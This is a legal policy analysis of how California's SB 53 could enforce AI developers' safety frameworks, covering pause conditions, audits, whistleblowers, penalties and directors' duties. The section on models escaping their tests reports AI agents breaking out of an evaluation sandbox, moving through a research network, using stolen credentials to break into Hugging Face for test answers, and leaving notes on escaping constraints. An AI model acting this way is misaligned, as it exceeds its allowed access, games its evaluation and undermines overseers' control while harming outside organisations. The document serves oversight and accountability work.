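The legislature considered a much more useful rule for enforcing pause conditions. Amendments in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, would have added a fifth kind of incident, in which a model reaches one of the developer's own risk thresholds for the first time. The developer in the example would have had to tell the Attorney General by 17 February, who could then have asked whether training had stopped. The final Act does not include this category.

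SB 53 did not require Anthropic to announce the training delay it began in November 2026, and it would not require the company to announce that training had resumed early.

### Redactions

A developer may redact the documents it publishes under the Act when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

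The developer in the example might black out a paragraph about when it completed its security upgrade, arguing that the details would help attackers. Readers would know that something about security was missing, but not that the paragraph showed a gap of 11 weeks. The Attorney General could argue that hiding the dates was not "necessary". He would need to see the original to argue this well, and SB 53 does not expressly entitle him to it. SB 1047 would have let him request unredacted copies.

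The five-year retention rule applies only to information that a developer removed from a published document. The best evidence of a missed pause would probably be test results, staff messages and security reviews that were never in such a document, and the Act has no rule about how long a developer must keep those.

### Employees

A tip would most likely come from someone inside the company. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain managers and colleagues. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A security engineer who reported the continued training on 3 February would qualify without having to show danger,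 because breaking the framework violates the Act. If the promise to pause were only in a voluntary document such as Anthropic's RSP, she would generally need evidence of danger or of a false statement. An engineer who only ran the training cluster might not be a covered employee, though California's general whistleblower law also protects employees who report violations. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed eligibility. Contractors, for example, lost the protection the July bill would have given them.

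### What the Attorney General could demand

SB 53 gives the Attorney General no power to inspect a developer or demand its records. He would have to rely on California's general law on state investigations (Government Code sections 11180 and following), which lets the head of a state department investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction and subpoena documents and witnesses before filing a lawsuit. The Attorney General heads the state's Department of Justice and is the only official who can enforce SB 53's penalties, and nothing in the Act takes this power away, so it should cover a suspected breach of a framework.

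The Attorney General doesn't need proof of a violation to issue a subpoena, but he does need to know roughly what to ask for. If the company objected, a court would consider whether the demand was specific enough and relevant to an investigation he was entitled to conduct. A demand for all cyber tests and training records for one model between 1 February and 30 April should pass, but a demand for everything the company had ever written about safety probably would not. The company could also withhold confidential legal advice. If its lawyers had discussed whether to keep training, that advice might include some of the most revealing messages.

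Once he had sued, he could use the ordinary tools of civil litigation, such as questioning executives under oath. He would have to prove his case on the balance of probabilities, not beyond reasonable doubt. For the clause in the example, he would need to establish four facts:

1. **The clause was in force on 2 February.** The developer may have replaced that version of the framework and removed it from its website, but he could subpoena it.
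2. **The model had crossed the threshold.** A clear test score would prove this. It would be much harder to prove if the framework left the conclusion to executives who never recorded one.
3. **The security controls were not in place.** The developer's own project records and security reviews should show when it finished them.
4. **Training continued.** This is probably the easiest fact to prove, since a training run normally leaves dated logs and saved copies of the model.

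A developer could make the second fact almost impossible to prove by postponing the test. Without a test result, the Attorney General would have to reconstruct what the model could do in February, perhaps by having experts test a saved copy. If the framework set a fixed testing schedule, he could sue over the missed test instead. A pause condition is therefore easier to enforce when the framework also specifies when the developer must check whether it applies.

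### The audit that the legislature removed

The July 2025 amendments also included a way to detect a missed pause without a tip. From 1 January 2030, they would have required each large developer to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, as the bill then called the framework, and listed any instances of substantial noncompliance.

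The developer would have had to give the auditor everything it had produced to comply with the Act and anything else reasonably necessary for the assessment. An auditor checking the clause in the example could have asked for the February test and the training logs. The audit team would have needed expertise in corporate compliance and the technical safety of foundation models. The auditor would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary within 30 days of finishing the audit, and the developer would have kept the full report for five years.

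The auditor would also have had to identify any parts of the protocol too unclear to check. This would have weakened the incentive to write vaguely, because a developer that replaced "we will stop training" with "we will take appropriate action" might have had to explain the change to the Attorney General after the next audit.

A breach in February might not have appeared in an audit report until the following year, and the auditor might have decided that a short delay in stopping was not "substantial" noncompliance. But the audits would have given the Attorney General a regular source of information that did not depend on an employee risking her career.

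The committee argued that the public should not expect developers to assess themselves without independent oversight, any more than a teacher would let students grade their own exams. It acknowledged that commenters on the draft of the governor's report had warned that the field was immature and lacked standards, and that evaluators had trouble getting access to the systems. The committee chose 2030 to give the market about four years to develop, and argued that the requirement would help create that market.

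By September, the bill no longer required audits. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists the audit requirement among several provisions removed or narrowed to address opponents' concerns. Developers now have to disclose how far third parties were involved in assessing a model, and a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

### What has come since

California passed two laws about AI auditors in 2026, and Illinois passed a law that requires audits. Governor Newsom's approval of the California bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, became official on 9 September. The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organization that supported both, described them as companion bills.

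AB 1405 concerns the registration of AI auditors, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) analyzed an earlier version, which would have required auditors to enroll with the state's Government Operations Agency and meet minimum standards when conducting audits under any state statute. If the final law kept those rules, they would apply to any audit required by SB 53, but SB 53 does not require one.

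SB 813 creates a state designation, "independent verification organization", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The same agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria. An organization may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the payment cannot depend on the result. SB 813's definition of an AI audit includes checks of the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law, so a developer could hire an auditor to check whether it had followed its SB 53 framework.

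GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that the law does not require anyone to hire one of these organizations or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or deploying AI. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the arrangement "voluntary". The organizations must report to the agency and the legislature every year on their own methods, funding and governance, but not on what they found at a particular company.

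SB 813 gives developers a modest reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. A developer worried about such lawsuits might therefore pay for an audit, though it would have good reason not to if it knew it had failed to pause when its own conditions required it.

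*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that Illinois' SB 315 makes third-party review a "hard obligation", while California leaves it optional. The Illinois audits are due to start in 2028. CSIS treats them as the counterpart of the audit requirement that California dropped, so they probably also cover compliance with a developer's framework.

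| Measure | Does it check compliance with a framework? | Is an audit compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 version (not enacted) | Yes | Yes, every year from 2030 |
| AB 1405 (California, 2026) | Not by itself; it deals with the registration of auditors | Apparently not |
| SB 813 (California, 2026) | Only if a developer chooses an audit of this kind | No |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Probably | Yes, from 2028 |

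The Illinois audits could help California. If Anthropic also used its FCF to comply with the Illinois law, an auditor there would check the promises that California can enforce. California's Attorney General could then try to subpoena the audit report.

### Trust, but who verifies?

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that SB 53 has "no systematic way to verify compliance". It expects the state to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, and to act only in fairly egregious cases. It cites the governor's report, in which Bommasani and colleagues called independent verification necessary because companies can distort what the public understands.

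The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* defended the law's approach in November 2026, saying that it "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". The report called SB 53 a "critical first step" and said that California would need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and make sure the government received enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers, Michael Chen, has since joined OES, which receives the confidential summaries.

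The law's defenders also want stronger verification, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. But "empowers" overstates what the statute does. It gives OES documents to read and lets the Attorney General sue, but it doesn't let either inspect a developer. New York's RAISE Act at least creates an office to oversee developers.

SB 53 works better for checking claims about released models than claims about pauses in training. If a developer reports that its model cannot help with a cyberattack, outside researchers can test the model and publish the results. They cannot test a model that is still in training, and testing the version released in September would not show whether the developer had stopped training in February.

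## What has happened to suspected breaches since January 2026?

By early December 2026, no developer had publicly paid a penalty under SB 53 for breaking its framework. Attorney General Rob Bonta had sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that its models carried out during a test, but the claims reported in the press are based on older, more general California law. Critics have accused OpenAI and Google of breaking their frameworks since the Act took effect, and the best documented accusation depends on a few lines in a table.

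### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the "High" level, but treated it as "High" as a precaution because it couldn't rule this out.

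OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High in cybersecurity. These safeguards are meant to protect the company from a model that deceives its developers or works against them.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had already conceded many of the facts behind the allegation. It monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and it wrote in the system card that this monitoring did not prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which OpenAI justifies its protections.

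OpenAI disputed that its framework required the safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It added that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and would clarify it in a future version. An OpenAI spokesperson said the model had not shown long-range autonomy and that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

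The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked this autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which gives The Midas Project's account, Gallagher says that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, came to the same conclusion.

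The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It has taken no public action on the allegation.

### How a court might read the clause

A court would first have to find that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's SB 53 framework in February, which it probably was. The court would then have to interpret three passages in that document.

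| Passage | In favour of The Midas Project | In favour of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards column for High cyber capability requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. | It does not mention autonomy. | The column's heading calls its contents "guidelines". |
| The risk column in the same row warns of models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. | It describes a danger and does not set a condition. | It shows which danger the safeguards are for. |
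| A separate table suggests requiring a misalignment report when a model has long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category. | This already covers autonomous cyber models, so the cyber row should add something. | It links misalignment safeguards to autonomy. |

The Midas Project's reading fits the wording better. To accept OpenAI's reading, a court would have to add a condition from the risk column to the safeguards column. OpenAI could strengthen its case with drafts or emails from 2025 showing that its staff had always intended the condition to apply there. The note in the system card is weaker evidence, because OpenAI published it on the day of the release, when it already needed the narrower reading.

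In contract cases, California courts can resolve a remaining ambiguity against the party that wrote the text. A framework isn't a contract, and a court might hesitate to penalize a company under an unclear rule. But OpenAI wrote the rule and could have fixed it. Even if OpenAI just drafted the clause badly, it may still have breached it, because SB 53's duty to comply does not mention intent.

OpenAI would have a much better chance of winning if the court accepted its reading, because the case would then depend on whether the model had long-range autonomy. The company admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. The Attorney General could cite another passage in the same system card, where the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. That suggests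 persistence, but finding software bugs for hours doesn't show that the model could run an attack without direction.

He could also argue that OpenAI treated uncertainty inconsistently. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but it assumed that the model lacked autonomy even though it could not measure autonomy well. OpenAI would answer that its internal experts had reviewed the evidence. A court would probably be reluctant to overrule them about a capability that specialists cannot yet measure.

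A claim that OpenAI misled the public would be weaker. The system card's introduction mentions "activating the associated safeguards", which could give the wrong impression, but the card later discloses the gap.

Gallagher describes a similar dispute over Google. On 12 February, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said the existing evaluations applied, then said Google had carried out additional ones. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on that model.

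If that is correct, Google may have violated SB 53's separate duty to publish a transparency report by the time it deployed the model. The Attorney General would need Google's internal records to confirm the inference. Gallagher also reports that in 2025, before the Act applied, xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own limit for dishonesty.

### When models escaped from their tests

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and tested how well its models could hack. The models were in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software. They found an unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into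 Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials, looking for the answers to their test. Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

That same month, Anthropic said its Claude models had escaped test environments and entered the systems of three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Google's and Meta's models also entered other companies' systems during tests, as cash's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken* reported.

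**Did the developers have to report these incidents?** Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and nobody has reported any such harm from these break-ins. KQED concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, partly because the law excludes "the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running".

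That conclusion is too broad. The fourth kind of incident, a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls, does not require anyone to be hurt. In AGORA's copy of the Act, the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, and nobody told the models to escape from the sandbox or deceive OpenAI, so the exclusion probably does not apply.

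The Attorney General would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI. Exploiting a software flaw gets around a control but doesn't necessarily deceive anyone. The use of stolen credentials may have deceived Hugging Face's systems, but the Act refers to deception of the developer. In a letter to OpenAI on behalf of 15 states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) cited press reports that an agent had left notes explaining how later agents could escape OpenAI's constraints. Those notes would be better evidence of deception if the agent had hidden them from OpenAI's monitoring.

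He would also have to show that the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. An autonomous cyberattack is one of the dangers the Act lists, and he could argue that models able to break into Hugging Face might cause far more damage elsewhere. OpenAI could reply that stealing test answers falls far short of causing a billion dollars in property damage. OpenAI has a reasonable argument that it owed no report, but the statute is less clear on this than the press coverage suggested.

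OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but whether it reported the attack to OES is not public. Anthropic's duty to report would depend on whether Claude deceived the company or simply used a connection that staff had left open.

The 15-day deadline starts the day a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its models poorly may have longer to report. By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026). OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of training and evaluation data for other incidents, and expected the search might take months.

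**Did they breach a framework?** An incident that a developer need not report can still be a breach. The Preparedness Framework says that if a model reaches "Critical" cyber capability, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. This is a real pause condition, and several experts thought the Hugging Face attack had triggered it, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*

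A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and develop working exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, thought a plain reading covered the attack, but he acknowledged that the flaws the models exploited might not have been serious enough for the first test. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold and said it was reviewing the incident.

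Even if the models had reached this level, the pause might have been short. Read literally, the clause lets OpenAI resume development once it has *specified* the safeguards, even if it hasn't built them. A stricter passage elsewhere in the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risks during development. A court would have to decide how to reconcile the two passages.

The attack also weakened OpenAI's February defence that models with High cyber capability need misalignment safeguards only when they also have long-range autonomy. Models that operated independently for days would seem to have that autonomy. OpenAI could still argue that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment".

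In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding under California law, but in July she called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. If OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework had become its only SB 53 framework by then, the company could have ignored its own pause condition without breaching the law's compliance duty.

Anthropic's split between the RSP and the FCF creates the same problem. The RSP's promises of delay applied to the three break-ins only if a "highly capable" model was involved, and Anthropic says it has not yet had one. Gallagher writes that the FCF defines tiers of risk but attaches "no binding mitigations" to them. Anthropic has probably revised the FCF since. But if Gallagher's description is still accurate, the FCF has no binding pause condition, and a model's escape would not in itself breach it. The Attorney General would need to find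 a more specific promise that Anthropic had broken, such as one about how it responds to incidents.

### OpenAI's proposal to amend SB 53

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it.

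The proposal would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it would mainly require developers to watch for such conduct. The published wording does not clearly require them to report what they find to the state. The proposal also would not help much with pause conditions, because a company can keep training a model past its own threshold without the model attacking anyone.

Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes AI control systems, said that the changes could protect OpenAI by raising costs for smaller competitors, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had warned Newsom in 2025 that early-stage companies often cannot absorb such costs. This objection would be weaker if the new duties applied only to large frontier developers.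 Calvin welcomed OpenAI's request because many policymakers still do not realize that a model can be dangerous before its release.

OpenAI made its proposal in the last days of the legislative session, and the Legislature does not appear to have adopted it. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still listed incident reporting among California's unfinished tasks.

### What the Attorney General has done

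Bonta began preparing for AI cases before SB 53 took effect. In late 2025, he announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). In February 2026, he told Reuters about a program for AI oversight, accountability and regulation that would build expertise within his office, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*.

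His examples in that interview were mainly about consumer protection, such as chatbots that have sexual conversations with children, but he said that California was still watching how OpenAI kept its products safe. He also said, about xAI's sexualized images, that a company is not forgiven for its past conduct just because it stops. If he takes the same view of SB 53, a developer could not expect to escape a penalty by correcting its conduct after a breach.

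Other states reacted publicly to the Hugging Face attack before California did. In a 3 August letter that California did not sign, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's told OpenAI to preserve its records and asked it to stop tests of advanced hacking until it could run them safely. They wrote that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws.

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks at OpenAI. The department also said it is monitoring whether the AI industry complies with California law. Bonta said developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to prevent cyberattacks during testing as well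 as after release. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

In mid-November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleged that the company's failure to secure and monitor its tests created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and said it was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

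Bonta can argue that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance because it endangered the public, without having to prove that OpenAI violated its own framework. SB 53 could still become part of the case, because a UCL claim can rest on a violation of another statute. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it missed signs that the models had escaped. If those assurances were materially false, they might violate SB 53's rule against false statements about managing catastrophic risk.

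California has announced no comparable action against Anthropic, though the FTC is conducting an industry-wide investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. The lack of a public case does not show that Anthropic has complied with the FCF. The Attorney General's office may be investigating without saying so, or it may not know about a breach that no employee has reported.

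From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires OES to report every year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General to report on what employees have disclosed. Both reports must be anonymized and aggregated, so they could show that developers had reported several incidents without revealing whether any of the reports came from Anthropic.

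## How much would a breach cost?

A large developer that violates its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Based on its reported revenue, Anthropic earns that much in about eight minutes. The total could be much higher if a court treated one failure to pause as many violations, but SB 53 has no rule for counting violations.

### The penalty

Under section 22757.15, as reproduced on Public.law, the penalty depends "upon the severity of the violation". The same maximum applies whether a developer breaks its framework, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or fails to publish a compliant document. The section penalizes only the developer, not the executives who made the decision.

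SB 53 doesn't define severity. A court would probably consider how dangerous the model was, how long the breach lasted and whether the developer knew about it. When courts set penalties under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), they must consider the defendant's assets and net worth. SB 53 mentions only severity, so a rich developer could argue that its wealth is irrelevant and that failing to pause deserves a penalty far below a million dollars if nobody was hurt.

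The legislature had considered a more detailed scale of penalties. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out amendments that would have based the maximum penalty on what the developer knew and whether it had created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe.

| Violation | Maximum in the July 2025 amendments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no material risk | $10,000, and none for a first violation that the developer cured within 30 days of notice | A report goes online a week late by mistake. |
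| Knowing but with no material risk, or unknowing with a material risk | $100,000 | A developer knowingly skips a promised test of a model that turns out to be harmless. |
| Knowing, with a material risk, first time | $1 million | A developer knowingly trains a dangerous model past its own pause condition. |
| Knowing, with a material risk, repeated | $10 million | It does the same with its next model. |

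By September, a single maximum penalty of $1 million had replaced these tiers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the cut from $10 million to $1 million among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

The cut affected fewer cases than those two figures suggest. The maximum for a first deliberate and dangerous breach stayed at one million dollars, and the maximum for lesser violations rose. The cut mainly benefited companies that knowingly and dangerously break their frameworks more than once. The legislature therefore removed the higher maximum where it would have been most useful, since these companies are also the most likely to treat the first penalty as a cost of doing business.

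The $1 million penalty per violation is a maximum, though both the bill's author and its critics described it as if it were fixed. Senator Wiener told a hearing that the amended bill would "establish a penalty of $1 million per violation", according to a CalMatters transcript. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected to "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error", according to a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The associations also asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation and for enforcement to focus on material failures. The final Act includes neither, so a developer that stopped training a day late could still owe a penalty, though probably a small one.

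SB 1047 would have based the penalty on the cost of the computing power used to train the model, with a maximum of 10 percent of that cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill generally applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum for a first violation would usually have been more than $10 million. For a model trained with a billion dollars' worth of computing power, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for later ones.

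But those penalties applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that trained past its own threshold without causing such harm or posing such a threat would have owed nothing under the formula, but it can owe up to $1 million under SB 53. SB 53 therefore covers more breaches, though it punishes the worst ones far less.

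The legislature knew of other ways to stop a penalty from becoming trivial. On 12 September 2025, the day before the final vote on SB 53, it approved an antitrust bill that raised fines for companies and introduced a penalty of up to $1 million for individuals. The bill also let fines exceed the stated amounts, up to the financial loss the violation caused (Gibson Dunn, *California State Legislature Approves Increased Penalties for Antitrust Violations*, 2025). SB 53 has no similar provision for a breach that earns a developer more than the maximum penalty.

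### When would a fine be enough to deter a breach?

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Annualized revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, not what the company earned over twelve months. At that rate, Anthropic takes in about $124,000 a minute, so $1 million is about eight minutes of revenue, and the abandoned $10 million maximum would have been about 81 minutes.

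The penalty is small next to the company, but a developer deciding whether to pause would compare it with the cost of pausing. If a six-week delay reduced Anthropic's revenue over those weeks by 1 percent, the company would lose about $75 million in revenue at the July rate. Its lost profit would be smaller because it would also save some expenses, but a delay that let a competitor win long-term customers could cost much more.

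A fine alone deters a company that cares only about money if

*p* × *n* × *F* > *G*,

where *p* is the probability that the company has to pay, *n* is the number of violations, *F* is the average penalty for each, and *G* is the gain from not pausing. If the gain is $100 million, the company is certain to pay, and every penalty is the maximum, the court would have to find more than 100 violations. With less certain enforcement or smaller penalties, it would need to find many more.

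| Probability of having to pay | Average penalty per violation | Violations needed to outweigh a $100 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 million | More than 100 |
| 50% | $1 million | More than 200 |
| 25% | $1 million | More than 400 |
| 25% | $250,000 | More than 1,600 |

The probability that Anthropic pays a penalty is the probability that the Attorney General learns of the breach, sues, and wins or settles. A failure to pause training is hard to detect, and a lawsuit is expensive for the state. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection relayed an estimate that enforcement staff could cost the Department of Justice at least several hundred thousand dollars. A single penalty might barely cover that, though an Attorney General may sue to set an example even when the case loses money.

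By the same formula, fines can deter developers from breaking promises that cost less to keep. If a developer thinks it has a 25 percent chance of paying one maximum penalty, the expected cost of a breach is $250,000. That should be enough to keep it from skipping a $100,000 outside test to save money, but not if the test would also delay a major release by a month.

Even raising the maximum fine to a billion dollars might not produce a pause, because a developer that finds its pause condition too expensive can usually delete it from its framework and publish the change without penalty. For a company that wants to continue, a larger fine would mostly strengthen the incentive to amend the framework openly rather than breach it secretly.

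### What is one violation?

The number of violations matters most in the formula, because a court can't impose a penalty of more than $1 million for each one. In the earlier example, a developer promised to stop training when a model crossed its threshold for cyberattacks, but kept training for 11 weeks until its security controls were ready.

| Unit | Violations in the example | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|
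| Each model | 1 | $1 million |
| Each clause of the framework | 1, or 2 if the developer also broke a promise to inform its board | $1 million or $2 million |
| Each day | 77 | $77 million |
| Each user | 0, because nobody outside the company could use the model yet | $0 |

Even if the court counted every day and imposed the maximum for each, the total would be less than a $100 million gain.

Counting violations by clause fits the Act fairly well, because the violation is a failure to comply with a framework and each broken clause is a separate failure. The Attorney General could argue for counting by day, since the duty to pause applied anew each day the controls were missing. But legislatures that want daily penalties often write "for each day" into the statute, and California did not do so in this Act. Counting by user makes little sense for a promise about training, though it might make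 more sense for a false statement about a released model, which could mislead every customer who read it.

California's consumer protection statutes do not precisely define a violation either, so courts have had to decide what counts as one. The largest recent example is the Attorney General's case against Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary Ethicon over surgical mesh. The trial judge found that the companies had deliberately circulated misleading instructions and marketing. The judge could fine them up to $2,500 for each violation, according to Bloomberg Law's *J&J Seeks SCOTUS Review of $302 Million Fine in Pelvic Mesh Case* (2022), and counted violations by the number of written and spoken communications.

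That produced 153,351 violations of the UCL and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law. At $1,250 each, the total was nearly $344 million, according to the California Court of Appeal (2022). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, supporting the companies, argued that when advertising is a process, courts should count the consumers targeted rather than the communications. Under that rule, five misleading brochures sent to the same person would be one violation.

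The California Court of Appeal upheld most of the judgment but struck out nearly $42 million for conversations with doctors, according to Justia's *California v. Johnson & Johnson*. The state had shown that the conversations took place but had no evidence of what Ethicon's representatives said in them, whereas the court could read the written instructions itself. The companies asked the US Supreme Court to review the remaining $302 million, arguing that the penalty violated due process, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

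Other California courts have counted violations differently. In *People v. Jayhill* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the state's Supreme Court counted the people who had heard the false statements rather than the statements. In *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), the appeal court upheld a penalty for misleading price comparisons that the trial judge had calculated by the day. The California Attorney General (2023) cited *Overstock* when opposing Johnson & Johnson's petition, and could cite it again to support daily counting under SB 53.

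But SB 53's maximum is 400 times the $2,500 in those consumer statutes. Under those statutes, judges can count hundreds of thousands of small violations and still reach a total a large company can pay. At SB 53's maximum, the violations in the Johnson & Johnson case would have come to about $275 billion, more than four times Anthropic's annualized revenue. This suggests the legislature expected only a few violations per case. A court that counted days or users could still avoid an absurd total by imposing a small amount for each, since the Act lets it adjust for severity.

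Given the struck-out $42 million, an Attorney General who counted violations by day would probably have to prove that the developer trained the model without the security controls on each of the 77 days. Training logs might show this, but they might also show that a hardware fault stopped the run for two weeks in March.

A court will probably count a missed pause as one violation or a few. The Attorney General could add separate violations if the developer also published a false transparency report or failed to report an incident. A penalty of a few million dollars is therefore more likely than one of $77 million, unless courts count each day as a separate violation.

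### Can directors treat the penalty as a price?

Suppose a memo to Anthropic's board recommends that training continue because pausing would cost $100 million, while ignoring the pause condition in the company's framework would cost at most $2 million in penalties. Under Delaware corporate law, the directors could not lawfully follow that recommendation, even though it makes sense by the formula above.

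Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Directors of any Delaware corporation may take business risks, but they may not knowingly cause the company to break the law, even if they sincerely believe it will make money for shareholders. Delaware's Court of Chancery applied this principle in the *Massey Energy* case (2011), in which shareholders alleged that a coal company's managers had knowingly put profit ahead of mine safety laws. The principle also covers other states' laws, such as SB 53.

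Delaware lets a company's charter protect directors from having to pay damages for careless decisions, but not for knowing violations of law. So although SB 53 itself penalizes only the company, a director who approved the memo could owe damages personally, and the memo would be the best evidence against the board.

The law and economics scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel rejected the idea behind this rule in 1982. They argued that managers should break economic regulations when it is profitable, because the penalty reflects how much harm society thinks the violation does. That argument is weak for SB 53 because the legislature lowered the maximum penalty to satisfy opponents, and there is no sign that it had estimated the harm from a missed pause. In any case, Delaware courts have not adopted the argument.

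The directors' duty makes a binding pause condition much stronger than a million-dollar penalty alone would, but only if the violation is knowing. If Anthropic's lawyers advise that the FCF contains no duty to pause, or that an ambiguous clause does not apply, directors who honestly rely on that advice are not knowingly breaking the law. The duty also doesn't make the RSP binding. If SB 53 covers only the FCF, directors who ignore a pause condition in the RSP break company policy but not the law, unless they also make false statements about it.

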